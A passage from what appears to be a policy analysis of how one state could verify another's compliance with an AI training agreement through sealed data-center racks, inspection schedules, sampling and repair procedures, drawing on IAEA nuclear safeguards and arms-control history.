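Guarding the space around the racks could reduce the number of seals. The IAEA has a laser system that detects intrusions into a defined area, and offers it as an alternative to sealing each cask of spent nuclear fuel. By the end of 2024 it was working at five facilities in four states. But technicians enter a data hall much more often than people walk among stored casks, and B would have to match every crossing of the beam to an approved job.

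Electronic seals also break down. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9 percent for its cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments combined, which by its definition means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. At one failure per thousand, B would have about four failures each time it used 4,000 electronic seals. The figure doesn't measure how well the seals resist deliberate attack.

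### Whether the host may apply them

Having the inspecting side apply the seals while the host watches is the obvious arrangement, but it becomes expensive at a busy site. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, examines Sweden's planned underground repository for spent nuclear fuel. A sealed cask would travel from the packaging plant to the repository about once a day for decades. If inspectors had to attach, check and remove every seal, at least one of the two sites would need inspectors there permanently. The paper therefore considers seals that the operator could handle with the IAEA's approval.

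A could make a similar case for letting its own technicians reseal a rack after a repair, but B would then have to rely on A's account of what was inside when they sealed it. Nobody can check a repository's canister again once it is underground, whereas B could reopen a rack later and count the chips. But B could not reconstruct what those chips had computed while the rack was unsealed, unless a monitor had recorded the work.

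A sensible division would let A's technicians seal compartments that hold only fans or power supplies, using seals that B could read remotely or compare with photographs. B's inspectors would attach the seals that protect accelerators and monitors. This requires racks with separate compartments, so the two sides would have to agree on the division before anyone built the enclosures.

### Why neither side trusts equipment the other has handled

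When B brings an electronic seal to A's data center, both parties need to check it. Authentication is B's check that the seal is genuine and reports accurately. Certification is the check by A, as host, that the seal is safe and does not collect sensitive information. The UK government uses the term "equipment authentication" for both. Under its definition, the two parties approve a device as meeting an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information and restricted to agreed tasks.

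Each side's check of the seal undermines the other's, because only the side that handled the seal last has good grounds to trust it. A will want to take the seal apart before it sits a few centimetres from A's secret models. Once A's engineers have had it in their laboratory for a week, B can no longer be sure that it is the seal B sent. If B takes it home to check again, A can no longer rely on its own certification.

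Random selection avoids passing one device back and forth. One side makes a batch, the other picks some at random to dissect, and the two sides use the rest. Suppose A makes 1,100 seals for its 1,000 racks, and B picks 100 to dissect and decides where the others go. To open 54 racks unnoticed, A would need to have rigged about 60 seals, because it should expect B to dissect some of them. The chance that B dissects none of the 60 is only about 0.3 percent.

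The same procedure gives the host much weaker protection against spying. If B makes the 1,100 seals and A dissects 100, B may need only one seal with a hidden transmitter. A would find it with probability 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. A therefore has good reason to insist on passive seals wherever they are adequate. A can scan every one, and a small piece of metal and plastic that should contain no electronics has few places to hide a transmitter.

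These figures assume that dissection always reveals a rigged seal. If A built the same hidden weakness into the whole batch and B's laboratory could not recognise it, B could dissect any number of seals and find nothing unusual. Duplicate seals, one made by A and one by B on each closure, help because A would also have to defeat a seal from a factory it does not control. They also protect A, because if B broke its own seal to accuse A of cheating, A's seal would still be intact. However, duplicates double the number of seals, and the two sides need a rule for cases in which only one of a pair is damaged.

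Under joint design, engineers from both sides agree on every part and on what the device may report. Neither side then has to work out the purpose of an unfamiliar component, but each still has to confirm that the factory followed the drawings. Joint design therefore works best with random selection from the finished batch.

### The UK-Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tried joint design in a project that began in 2007. They worked on how a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. Norway first played Torland, an invented nuclear-armed state, while Britain played Luvania, an invented state without nuclear weapons. Luvania's inspectors made a familiarisation visit to Torland in 2008 and returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement of a mock weapon. The countries swapped roles in 2010, when Britain hosted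 a familiarisation visit as Torland.

The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that during the 2009 visit the teams field-tested their jointly designed information barrier for the first time, using two prototypes. Like the barrier in the Trilateral Initiative, it can identify an object only at the moment of measurement, so inspectors also need evidence that nobody swaps the object afterwards. British verification researchers use seals and monitored storage to maintain this chain of custody, which links what comes out of dismantlement to the object that inspectors identified at the start.

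Sealed racks would need the same combination. B could examine a rack thoroughly when A installs it, then rely on seals to show that it is still the same rack when B returns. The UK-Norway Initiative also considered what role states without nuclear weapons could play in verification, and states without leading AI laboratories could likewise help to design and test seals. The exercises showed that two countries with different secrets could build equipment together. But Britain and Norway are allies, the weapon was a mock-up and neither side had anything to gain by cheating, so the exercises could not show how well the equipment would work against a host determined to cheat.

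Allies can also quarrel over authentication. In a dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, American and British participants played a host state and a monitoring state. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that confusion and friction soon developed because the two teams had different expectations. The monitoring team had not expected to have to justify certain authentication tasks. Rivals would argue harder, so an agreement on sealed racks should list the permitted tests, and the reason for each, before inspections begin.

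### From an intact seal to a compliant rack

An inspector who finds every seal intact may want to report that the racks have complied with the agreement. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The seals cover every way into the rack.
2. Nobody can replace a seal, or remove it and put it back, unnoticed.
3. The inspectors' check is competent and would find any sign of interference.
4. Hardware that nobody has altered has done only permitted work.

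If the first three are true, nobody has opened the rack since B sealed it. The fourth is needed to infer the hardware's use from its condition. The argument also depends on the assumption that the rack was sound when B sealed it.

A rack has more ways in than a spent fuel cask, which is a thick container with a lid. The rack has doors and panels, and it needs openings for power, cooling and data. The heat alone makes a fully closed box impossible. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them would produce up to about 86 kilowatts.

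Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to remove the heat. Air could pass through a metallised foam that blocks any straight path to the inside, while radio measurements detect changes in the foam's shape. Liquid coolant could run through the boundary behind a similar protective layer. Or the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid crosses the boundary. Each design adds a part that B must inspect along with the seals.

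Power cables need attention because they can carry signals as well as current. A filter at the boundary could block the signals, but the filter would also need protection. Network cables are harder to secure because they are meant to carry information in and out, so B has to rely on the taps there. B can accept the first premise only if it has complete drawings of the enclosure, a separate safeguard for each opening, and the right to examine the surfaces between the seals.

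**No unnoticed replacement.** Independent findings on seal strength are discouraging. Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War designs. If a design stays in service for decades, an adversary also has that long to exploit any weakness it finds. Specialists raised this concern about the metal cap seal after it had been in use for more than 45 years. A state with an advanced chip industry might be especially hard to defend against because it already has equipment for making and measuring very small patterns.

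More elaborate enclosures have a better public record, but few exist. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices then on sale with the highest rating under FIPS-140, an American certification scheme for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still judge that a state could probably compromise the best current enclosures. They find it hard to estimate how much each additional device would cost the attacker, and that cost matters a lot when a useful violation requires dozens of racks.

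They also describe an enclosure that would work as its own seal. Its wall would contain a conductive mesh, and a circuit would derive a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting through the wall would change those properties and destroy the key, so the enclosure could no longer sign valid reports. This would strengthen the first two premises, because it would protect the whole wall instead of one latch. However, deriving the key might take seconds, so catching a fast attack might require separate sensors.

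Tired inspectors may overlook some damaged seals at a site with 4,000, but if a violator has opened many racks, they are very unlikely to overlook all of them. If they noticed each of 54 damaged seals only half the time, independently, the chance of missing all 54 would be negligible. But if the violator has found a way to open seals that leaves no trace the inspectors' reader can detect, the reader will miss every one. The inspecting party should therefore send some seals to a laboratory even when the reader finds them intact, and test its inspectors by including seals that its own staff have secretly altered.

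**Permitted use.** The fourth premise is false even for a perfect seal, because A can use part of the site's capacity for a forbidden run without opening a rack. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore expect that data center inspections could detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept some form of activity log.

Intact seals give B no evidence against cheating that leaves the racks closed. Suppose, for illustration, that B initially sees an 80 percent chance that A has complied, a 10 percent chance that A has opened racks to cheat, and a 10 percent chance that A has cheated without opening any, and that the seals would reveal an opening nine times in ten. If B finds all the seals intact, the probability that A opened racks falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. The probability that A cheated with the racks closed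 rises slightly, to about 11 percent, and better seals could not lower it, because the seals would have been intact in that case anyway.

To repair the argument, B has to replace the fourth premise with the claim that the monitors recorded all the work and that none of it was forbidden. Seals then support the conclusion only indirectly, by protecting the monitors. The IAEA already uses seals this way on its surveillance cameras.

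### Whether several weak layers are enough

The usual reply to evidence that seals are weak is that B would not rely on them alone. Petrie and Aarne think that tampering with a large fraction of a data center's accelerators undetected would probably be difficult even if individual seals were imperfect, and that adding layers of different defences would improve security further. If a seal, a camera and an access log each had an independent 50% chance of revealing an intrusion, an intruder would escape all three one time in eight.

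Baker has outlined how inspectors might protect monitoring mechanisms built into chips, with at least three layers of defence adapted from nuclear practice. By his rough estimate, direct inspection would cost less than, or about as much as, what states have accepted for nuclear non-proliferation. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking the signed statements that chips can already produce with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Rivals would still doubt the chips' statements, but the cameras and access records would give them separate evidence. Aarne adds that much of the technology is still a patchwork without common standards, and that states cannot really make an agreement about it until precise standards exist.

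The one-in-eight figure assumes that the layers are independent, but they are in A's building and use A's electricity, so a single staged power failure could affect both the camera and the access log. A can also practise on copies, but under the low-trust design it would still have to defeat every layer at once on each real attempt, while B needs to notice only one mistake. B could make practice less useful by changing camera positions without warning or by removing parts at short notice for laboratory examination.

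Layering is most convincing against the theft or alteration of dozens of racks, because A would have to defeat the protection many times. It is less convincing where one tap monitors a large group of racks, because A might need to interfere with only one enclosure to hide the work of all of them. B should therefore put its strongest and most varied protection on the few enclosures that hold monitors, and could accept simpler seals on the racks.

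## Inspection schedules: how often and how many

B learns that a seal is damaged only when its inspectors check it. If they came once a year, A could open 100 racks the day after they left and finish a forbidden run in about 16 days, and nobody would notice the damage for almost a year. B has to decide how often to visit, how many racks to check each time and how much warning to give. The IAEA has worked on the same questions since the early 1970s for nuclear facilities, where missing material could end up in a bomb.

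### Kinds of inspection

In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a plant under the ordinary terms of a safeguards agreement, compare its reports with its records, and confirm the location and amount of its nuclear material. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary, from 2022, classifies routine inspections by timing. The agency picks the date of a random inspection by chance. It gives less warning than the agreement normally requires for a short-notice inspection, and none for an unannounced one. In a continuous inspection, it follows a plant's key operations as they happen, whether or not inspectors are always on site.

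One visit can fit several of these descriptions. At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA uses inspections that are both random and at short notice, so the operator cannot predict the date and has little time to prepare. It also sometimes inspects two or more plants at once, because a state could otherwise move material from a plant that inspectors had just left to the next one on their route and have it counted twice. Racks can be moved too, so if A had several sites, B would need to record which racks were at each site or inspect the sites at the same time.

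B's inspectors will also make unscheduled visits. They will come to watch repairs, and they may demand a visit when they suspect something specific.

### How the IAEA sets its dates

The IAEA plans inspections around what a state would need to make a nuclear bomb. It starts with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

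The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. It makes the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built every factory it needs, tested the process with substitute materials, and finished all the non-nuclear components. The timeliness goal, the longest acceptable delay before detection, should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gave the goals in the table below for states where the agency had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities, and allowed longer ones for other states.

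| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The 2022 edition has replaced that glossary, but it still ties the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals. Inspections that meet these goals would not always detect a fast violator in time. Each goal is at least as long as the longest time in the conversion range, and a state that stole plutonium metal could have its bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month goal expired.

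A timely inspection must also be thorough enough to detect tampering. The detection probability is the chance that inspectors select at least one item that the state has tampered with and recognise the tampering. In 2001 the IAEA planned its sampling for either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance. It now commonly uses 20, 50 and 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. Even a 20 percent chance of detecting the theft of enough material for a bomb can deter a potential violator that has much more to lose than to gain.

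The rules on notice come from the IAEA's 1972 model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week elsewhere, but it may carry out some routine inspections without notice. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which opens more places to inspectors. The protocol requires at least 24 hours' notice, except when inspectors already on a site want to see another building there, in which case notice can be two hours or less.

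The model agreement also protects the host from too much inspection by keeping the number and length of routine inspections to the minimum needed and by setting annual ceilings in person-days. A person-day is one inspector's access to a plant for up to eight hours. The ceiling for a reactor or a sealed store is 50 person-days. For other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, it is 30 × √*L* person-days, or 450 if that is higher, where *L* is the amount of material in a weighted unit called the effective kilogram. Because of the square root, quadrupling the material at a large plant only doubles its ceiling.

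### Planning for a whole state

For years the IAEA applied these figures in much the same way to every plant of a given type. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, prescribed what inspectors should do at each type of plant and how often. The agency based them on the assumption that any state might already be able to turn stolen material into a weapon. It later began to look beyond individual plants because this system had missed undeclared facilities.

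Since the early 2000s the agency has increasingly planned inspections for each state as a whole. Its analysts list the plausible paths that state could take to acquire one significant quantity. For example, a state might take spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extract the plutonium in a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The analysts set a target for detecting these steps, such as a required probability of noticing the theft of one significant quantity within a certain time, and choose the visits that would meet it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) records that the agency drew up such plans for five states that year.

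The quantities and probabilities therefore remain in use, but two states with identical reactors can now get different schedules. The IAEA may consider only six factors, including the state's technical capabilities, the quality of its own accounting, its cooperation and whether it permits remote data transmission. The analysis of paths includes no judgement about whether the state intends to cheat.

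Rivals may find this flexibility hard to accept. If B's officials could raise the number of visits whenever their assessment of A changed, A would suspect them of doing so for political reasons. A and B could instead write the conditions for more or fewer visits into the agreement, or leave the assessment to the outside agency.

The United States and China have little experience of hosting inspections on such schedules. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards under voluntary agreements in the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including both countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's conclusions for those five states covered only selected facilities and allowed for material that the states had withdrawn from safeguards. The evidence that a great power will tolerate frequent visits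 comes mainly from arms-control treaties.

### A timeliness goal for computing

In the hypothetical data center, the counterpart of a significant quantity is the 10^25 operations needed for a forbidden run. Those operations would take about 80 days on 20 altered racks, or about 16 days on 100.

A state that steals ten times as many racks finishes its computation ten times sooner, whereas stealing ten times as much plutonium yields more bombs but does not produce the first one ten times sooner. B therefore cannot set one deadline for all violations, as a deadline of 80 days would be adequate for 20 altered racks but far too long for 100.

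The deadline must also leave time to react. The IAEA usually reports the results of an inspection to the state within 60 days, by which time 100 racks could have completed three forbidden runs and most of a fourth. B's inspectors would need to read the seals on the spot, and the agreement would have to specify what B may do that day.

Tracing paths through a whole state shortens the deadline further. Suppose A has 80 racks hidden in a warehouse. It then needs to alter only 20 at the sealed site to assemble 100, and if it could link all 100 efficiently, the run would take 16 days. B would have to detect a small theft quickly, which is the hardest combination. The right schedule for a sealed site therefore depends partly on how confident B is that A has no secret chips.

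Baker and colleagues limit their study to runs that use thousands of AI chips over several months. Twenty racks hold 1,440 accelerators and 100 racks hold 7,200, so the 100-rack run has enough chips to count as large-scale but lasts much less than several months.

### How many racks to check

B does not have to examine all 1,000 racks. Suppose A has altered *d* of the *N* racks, and B checks *n* of them at random. Any one altered rack escapes selection with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If B will accept a chance *b* of missing them all, it can set this expression equal to *b* and solve for *n*:

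*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

To decide how many items of nuclear material to check, the IAEA uses the formula *n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)) and rounds the answer up. Here *N* is the total number of items, *d* is the number altered, and *b* is the accepted chance that a random sample includes none of the altered ones. The same formula works for racks of AI hardware. Suppose A has 1,000 racks and B wants a 90 percent chance of detection, so *b* is 0.1. If A has altered 20 racks, B must check 109. If A has altered 100, B needs to check only 23.

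| Racks altered | Time to finish the run | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 161 days | 23 | 67 | 206 |
| 20 | about 80 days | 12 | 35 | 109 |
| 54 | about 30 days | 5 | 13 | 42 |
| 100 | about 16 days | 3 | 7 | 23 |

The formula is an approximation because it allows for B checking the same rack twice in one visit, which B would not do. For 20 altered racks, the exact calculation gives 108 instead of 109, a difference too small to matter.

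The calculation's other assumptions matter more. They are that A tampered before the visit, that the tampering left a trace, that the trace is still there when the inspectors arrive, and that B's check always recognises it. If the check succeeds only 70 percent of the time, B has to examine about 156 racks instead of 109 to have the same chance of finding one of the 20 tampered racks. That figure is correct only if the check's failures are independent. If A opens the seals by a method that B's equipment can never detect, a larger sample does not help.

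The selection must also be random. If A chose the racks, it would choose clean ones, and if B chose them, A might accuse it of picking those with the most interesting contents. Instead, for every draw, each side could write down a secret number. They would exchange cryptographic fingerprints of the numbers first, so that neither could change its number later, then reveal both numbers and add them. The last three digits of the sum would identify the rack. As long as one side picked its number at random, the other could not steer the result.

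Sampling does not suit the few enclosures that hold the monitors. If there were ten of these and A needed to interfere with only one, B would have to check nine to have a 90 percent chance of finding that one, so B may as well check all ten at every visit.

False alarms also limit the sample size. The IAEA generally keeps the probability that a statistical test wrongly indicates missing material to about 1 percent. If B's seal check had the same error rate for each rack, an inspection of 109 untouched racks would produce at least one false alarm two times in three. B could reduce false alarms by using a quick check on the whole sample, then a slower, more accurate one on the racks it flags and a few others. The IAEA's sampling plans combine less precise and more precise measurements in a similar way.

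### Many small visits or a few large ones

B could check 109 racks every 80 days or 23 racks every 16 days. Both plans require roughly 500 rack checks a year, but only the second includes a visit before 100 altered racks have finished their run.

The small visits also work against a small theft. A 20-rack run lasts long enough for five visits. Each visit misses all 20 altered racks with probability 0.977^20, or about 63 percent, but the chance that all five miss is only about 10 percent. B therefore gets its 90 percent detection either way, provided that it draws a new sample each time, because halving the number of altered racks doubles the length of the run and therefore the number of visits.

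The plan fails in the hidden warehouse case because 20 altered racks would be subject to one small visit instead of five, and B's chance of detection would be about 37 percent.

### Why A should not know the date

If inspectors visit every 16 days and A knows the dates, it can alter 110 racks instead of 100, start as soon as the inspectors leave, and finish its model in under 15 days. B will probably find the damage at the next visit, after the model is finished.

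Suppose instead that B decides each morning whether to send its inspectors, using a random draw with a 1-in-16 chance. The average number of visits stays the same, but A can no longer find a safe time to start. If A starts a 110-rack run, there is a better than even chance that inspectors will arrive before it ends and find an altered rack.

Random visits sometimes leave long gaps, and regular visits would work better against a violator who ignored the calendar. B could get the benefits of both by guaranteeing a maximum interval between visits and adding random ones. The IAEA's model agreement similarly combines planned routine inspections with a portion that come without warning.

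Unpredictability is even more important when A can remove the evidence. A broken seal stays broken, but A could unplug a forbidden cable and put it away before an expected visit. A week's notice would therefore greatly weaken random visits. If B announced a visit on the tenth day of a 16-day run, its inspectors would arrive on the seventeenth day, after the run had ended.

Game theorists treat this as an inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. A does best to cheat if B never visits, and to comply if B is certain to visit in time. But if A complies, B has paid for a visit it did not need. No fixed plan is stable, so both sides do best to be unpredictable.

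The size of the penalty determines how often B has to visit. Suppose A gains *G* from an undetected violation and loses *L* if B catches it in time to stop the run. If the probability of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* to A on average, which is negative when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is four times the gain, A should comply when *p* is above 20 percent.

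Late detection deters less because A keeps what it gained. The earlier condition, *p* × *L* > *G*, then applies, and the threshold for the same penalty rises to 25 percent. The difference is much larger when penalties are weak. If the loss is only half the gain, late detection cannot deter A even when it is certain, but timely detection still can if its probability is above two in three. A regime whose members doubt that anyone would punish a violation therefore has more reason to make detection fast.

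In this game, if neither side commits in advance, A cheats just often enough to make B's visits worth their cost. If a visit costs B 1 percent of the harm from an undetected violation and catches a violation 90 percent of the time, A will cheat in about 1.1 percent of periods. A heavier penalty does not change this figure, because B responds by visiting less. B can do better by announcing a rate of random visits slightly above the threshold and sticking to it. A then has no reason to cheat, but B will have to justify to its treasury every year the spending on inspections that find no violations.

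These results depend on A making the same calculation as B. A government that expects its rival to break the agreement first, or thinks that one secret model would decide a war, may put *G* so high that no realistic schedule will deter it.

### Workload, secrecy and remote monitoring

If two inspectors need half an hour for each rack, checking 23 racks takes them two working days, or four person-days. Seven visits a year would take 28 person-days, and 23 visits would take 92. The larger figure is nearly twice the IAEA's ceiling for a sealed store, but about a fifth of the 450 person-days that any large plutonium plant may have to accept.

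The person-day figures exclude travel, which can be most of the work. If A's 1,000 racks were spread across 14 data centers of about 5,000 accelerators each, a random sample of 23 racks would usually require visits to 11 or 12 of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites of this size, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. B could save time by stationing inspectors in A's country, but A's security service would soon learn to watch for them leaving their base.

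An inspectorate's workload tends to grow. The IAEA began its report for 2018 by noting that the effort it needed to meet its legal obligations was still increasing. Baker counts both money and interruptions to the host's work as burdens of inspection, and thinks states are probably less willing to accept them for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security remains a lower priority.

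Every visit also brings foreigners close to A's secrets. Baker points out that states have accepted comparable risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and hosts have long allowed inspectors and their equipment near sensitive things. At plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, the IAEA can make unannounced inspections, which give inspectors quick access to the machines but limit them to agreed activities, such as visual observation, radiation measurements, sampling and seal checks. B could likewise arrive at A's data hall without warning and still keep to an agreed route.

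Remote monitoring would reduce the number of visits. Cameras, power meters and electronic seals can report within minutes, faster than any inspector could travel to the site, and they are the only realistic defence against a 39-hour run on all 1,000 racks. However, A has to let data leave its most sensitive building, and B has to trust a signal that crosses A's network. The IAEA can use remote transmission only where the state allows it.

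Remote monitoring does not eliminate travel either. If each of 4,000 electronic seals gave one false signal in ten years, B would receive about one a day. B could not investigate them all in person, and a violator who knew this could hide a real opening among the false signals.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the two approaches for the simpler task of tracking chips. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if the host let them in. A chip could instead prove roughly where it was by answering signals from several distant servers, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. This would need no visit and would reveal only a general location. But if A extracted the chip's secret key, another device could answer in its place, so the method probably has to wait for more secure chips.

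For now, random visits and remote reporting work best together, and the IAEA has a practical way of combining them. A fuel plant's operator can send daily records of its receipts, work in progress and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Because the operator files each record before it knows whether inspectors will come, it cannot tailor the figures to a visit. A could send B the fingerprint of a similar record every evening, listing the position of each rack and the seals in use, and reveal the contents only for days that B picked at random. A few surprise visits would then test A's records for the whole year, because A would have to lie every day without knowing when B would check.

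### Three inspections or seven

Two governments may still fail to agree on a number after doing this arithmetic. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground shocks at a distance but could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Western powers wanted the right to inspect some suspicious sites in person each year.

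In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three.

Better instruments could explain part of the American retreat from 20 inspections to seven, but science did not settle the number. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even officials within President Kennedy's administration disagreed over how many were necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about where inspectors could go. In a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, Kennedy objected to limiting inspections to earthquake zones, because an unexplained shock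 where earthquakes were rare would be especially suspicious.

In March 1963 *Towards a Test Ban*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argued that the remaining gap between three and seven inspections had no real significance for either country, and urged the negotiators to pick a number in between. They never agreed on one. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would permit no inspections at all. The envoys did not press the point, and said their governments would accept a ban without inspection that covered three environments. The treaty they concluded that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

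For sealed racks, the difference between three visits and seven could matter. Suppose B visits on random days of the year with almost no notice and checks 23 racks each time. A 100-rack run would then face about an 11 percent chance of timely detection with three visits and about 25 percent with seven. By the formula above, three visits deter A only if its loss would be at least about eight times its gain, while seven are enough if the loss is about three times the gain. When the loss falls between those values, the extra four visits decide whether cheating pays. Outside that range, they would not change A's decision, and the *Crimson* was right that the difference is not worth arguing over.

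Test-ban inspections differed in that inspectors would have gone to the site of a recorded shock rather than a place chosen by lot. But under any annual quota, once B has used its last visit, A knows it will not be inspected again until January and could exploit the gap. If seven visits fall on random days, the last comes in mid-November on average, leaving about 46 days, almost enough for three 100-rack runs. With three visits, the average gap is about 91 days. B could save one visit until the last day of December, or the two states could agree on a daily probability of a visit instead of a yearly number.

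A low starting number of inspections can be raised later. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends that AI verification start with a limited system that has flexible powers and methods that can expand. Three visits a year to sealed racks would be weak protection, but they would let each side learn how much the other's inspectors saw.

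## Permitted openings: repairs, upgrades and emergencies

Parts inside A's racks will fail between B's inspections, and A will want to replace them. Nuclear stores rarely have this problem, because spent fuel sits idle and can stay sealed in a cask for decades. An AI rack runs day and night at high power, and many of its parts wear out. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes one current model, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet with 18 server trays and nine switch trays. A thousand such racks would contain 27,000 trays.

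Racks also become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. If A replaced its racks on that cycle, it would install about 260 to 370 new racks a year, and B would have to examine each one from scratch.

### How many openings a year

The best recent failure figures come from a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Many interruptions, such as those caused by software bugs, need only a restart. Of the 678 interruptions the paper classifies, 370 involved parts inside a server that a technician might have to replace, mostly accelerator memory and devices on the server's internal data links.

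If each of those servers held eight accelerators, a common design, the estimate for A's site is:

- 72,000 ÷ 8 = 9,000 servers
- 9,000 × 2.3 ÷ 1,000 = 20.7 interruptions a day, or about 7,560 a year
- 7,560 × 370 ÷ 678 = about 4,100 repairs a year

A would therefore open racks about 11 times a day, or each rack about four times a year. Two other sources give figures of the same order. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 newer accelerators, where ten of the 17 recorded failures had error codes that call for only a reset, reboot or restart. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM experienced hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. The table assumes that IBM's percentages refer to servers with eight accelerators.

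| Source | Measured rate | Failures a year at A's site | Possible repairs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 7,560 | 4,100 |
| Lablup | 17 failures in 55 days | 16,100 | 6,600 |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE* | 2–5% a month | 2,200–5,400 | Many of these |

The figure of 4,100 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 accelerators, which would give A nearly three times as many interruptions. On the other hand, some faulty parts recover after a reset. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one deployment in which 89 of 99 recorded failures resolved automatically. This means only that the work resumed, sometimes on other machines, so the broken server may still have needed a technician.

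Even under the middle estimate, if failures were spread evenly, A would have a legitimate reason to open about 165 different racks in any 16 days. A forbidden run of that length needs only 100 racks, so seals alone are not enough, and B also has to know what happened during each opening.

### From request to fresh baseline

No agreed procedure exists for opening AI racks, but nuclear practice and the enclosure proposals suggest one:

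1. A files a request that names the rack, the fault and the part to be replaced. It uses an electronic mailbox like the IAEA's, in which an operator cannot change or remove an entry after depositing it.
2. B receives an agreed period of notice, perhaps 24 hours. A switches off the faulty server in the meantime, and a power meter confirms that it is off.
3. B's inspector examines the seal and the outside of the rack before anyone touches them.
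4. The inspector removes the old seal and keeps it for the laboratory. A's technician opens only the compartment with the fault, while screens hide unrelated equipment.
5. Both sides photograph and weigh every part that goes in or out, and record its serial number.
6. B chooses the replacement at random from a stock of spares that both sides have locked.
7. The inspector attaches a new seal, and both sides sign a fresh baseline. This is a new reference record of the rack's parts, its power use and its result on a standard test.

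The inspector has to examine the seal before the repair starts because A may already have tampered with the rack. If so, the repair would give A an excuse to destroy the evidence.

Checking the replacement is the weakest part of the procedure. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect an advanced chip fully without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. B can still dissect a random sample, as it would with seals. Suppose A tried to use repairs to fit altered boards in 360 servers, or 20 racks' worth. If B dissected 41 of the year's 4,100 replacement boards and could recognise the alteration, it would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one altered board, but it would probably miss a single altered board meant for a server beside a monitor.

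Operators already have a suitable test for the baseline. Salpekar and colleagues look for faulty servers by running a training job that should give exactly the same result every time and checking which servers' results differ. This test would reveal a board that computed wrongly, but not one with a hidden transmitter.

The procedure need not add much delay if an inspector is nearby. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that, on a platform with about 2,000 accelerators, the average time to return a faulty server to service fell from 55.5 hours to about five, including about four and a half hours of testing. These times apply only when a replacement is available at once. In practice, the vendor's service schedule was the main bottleneck, and A would also have to coordinate the vendor's visit with an inspector's.

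### Who keeps the removed board

A will not want B to take a failed board away, because its storage may still contain parts of a secret model or the keys that protect it. B also has reason not to leave the board with A, because it may still carry a working accelerator. In the GB300 design, for example, two accelerators and one processor share a module, so replacing the module when one accelerator fails also removes one that works.

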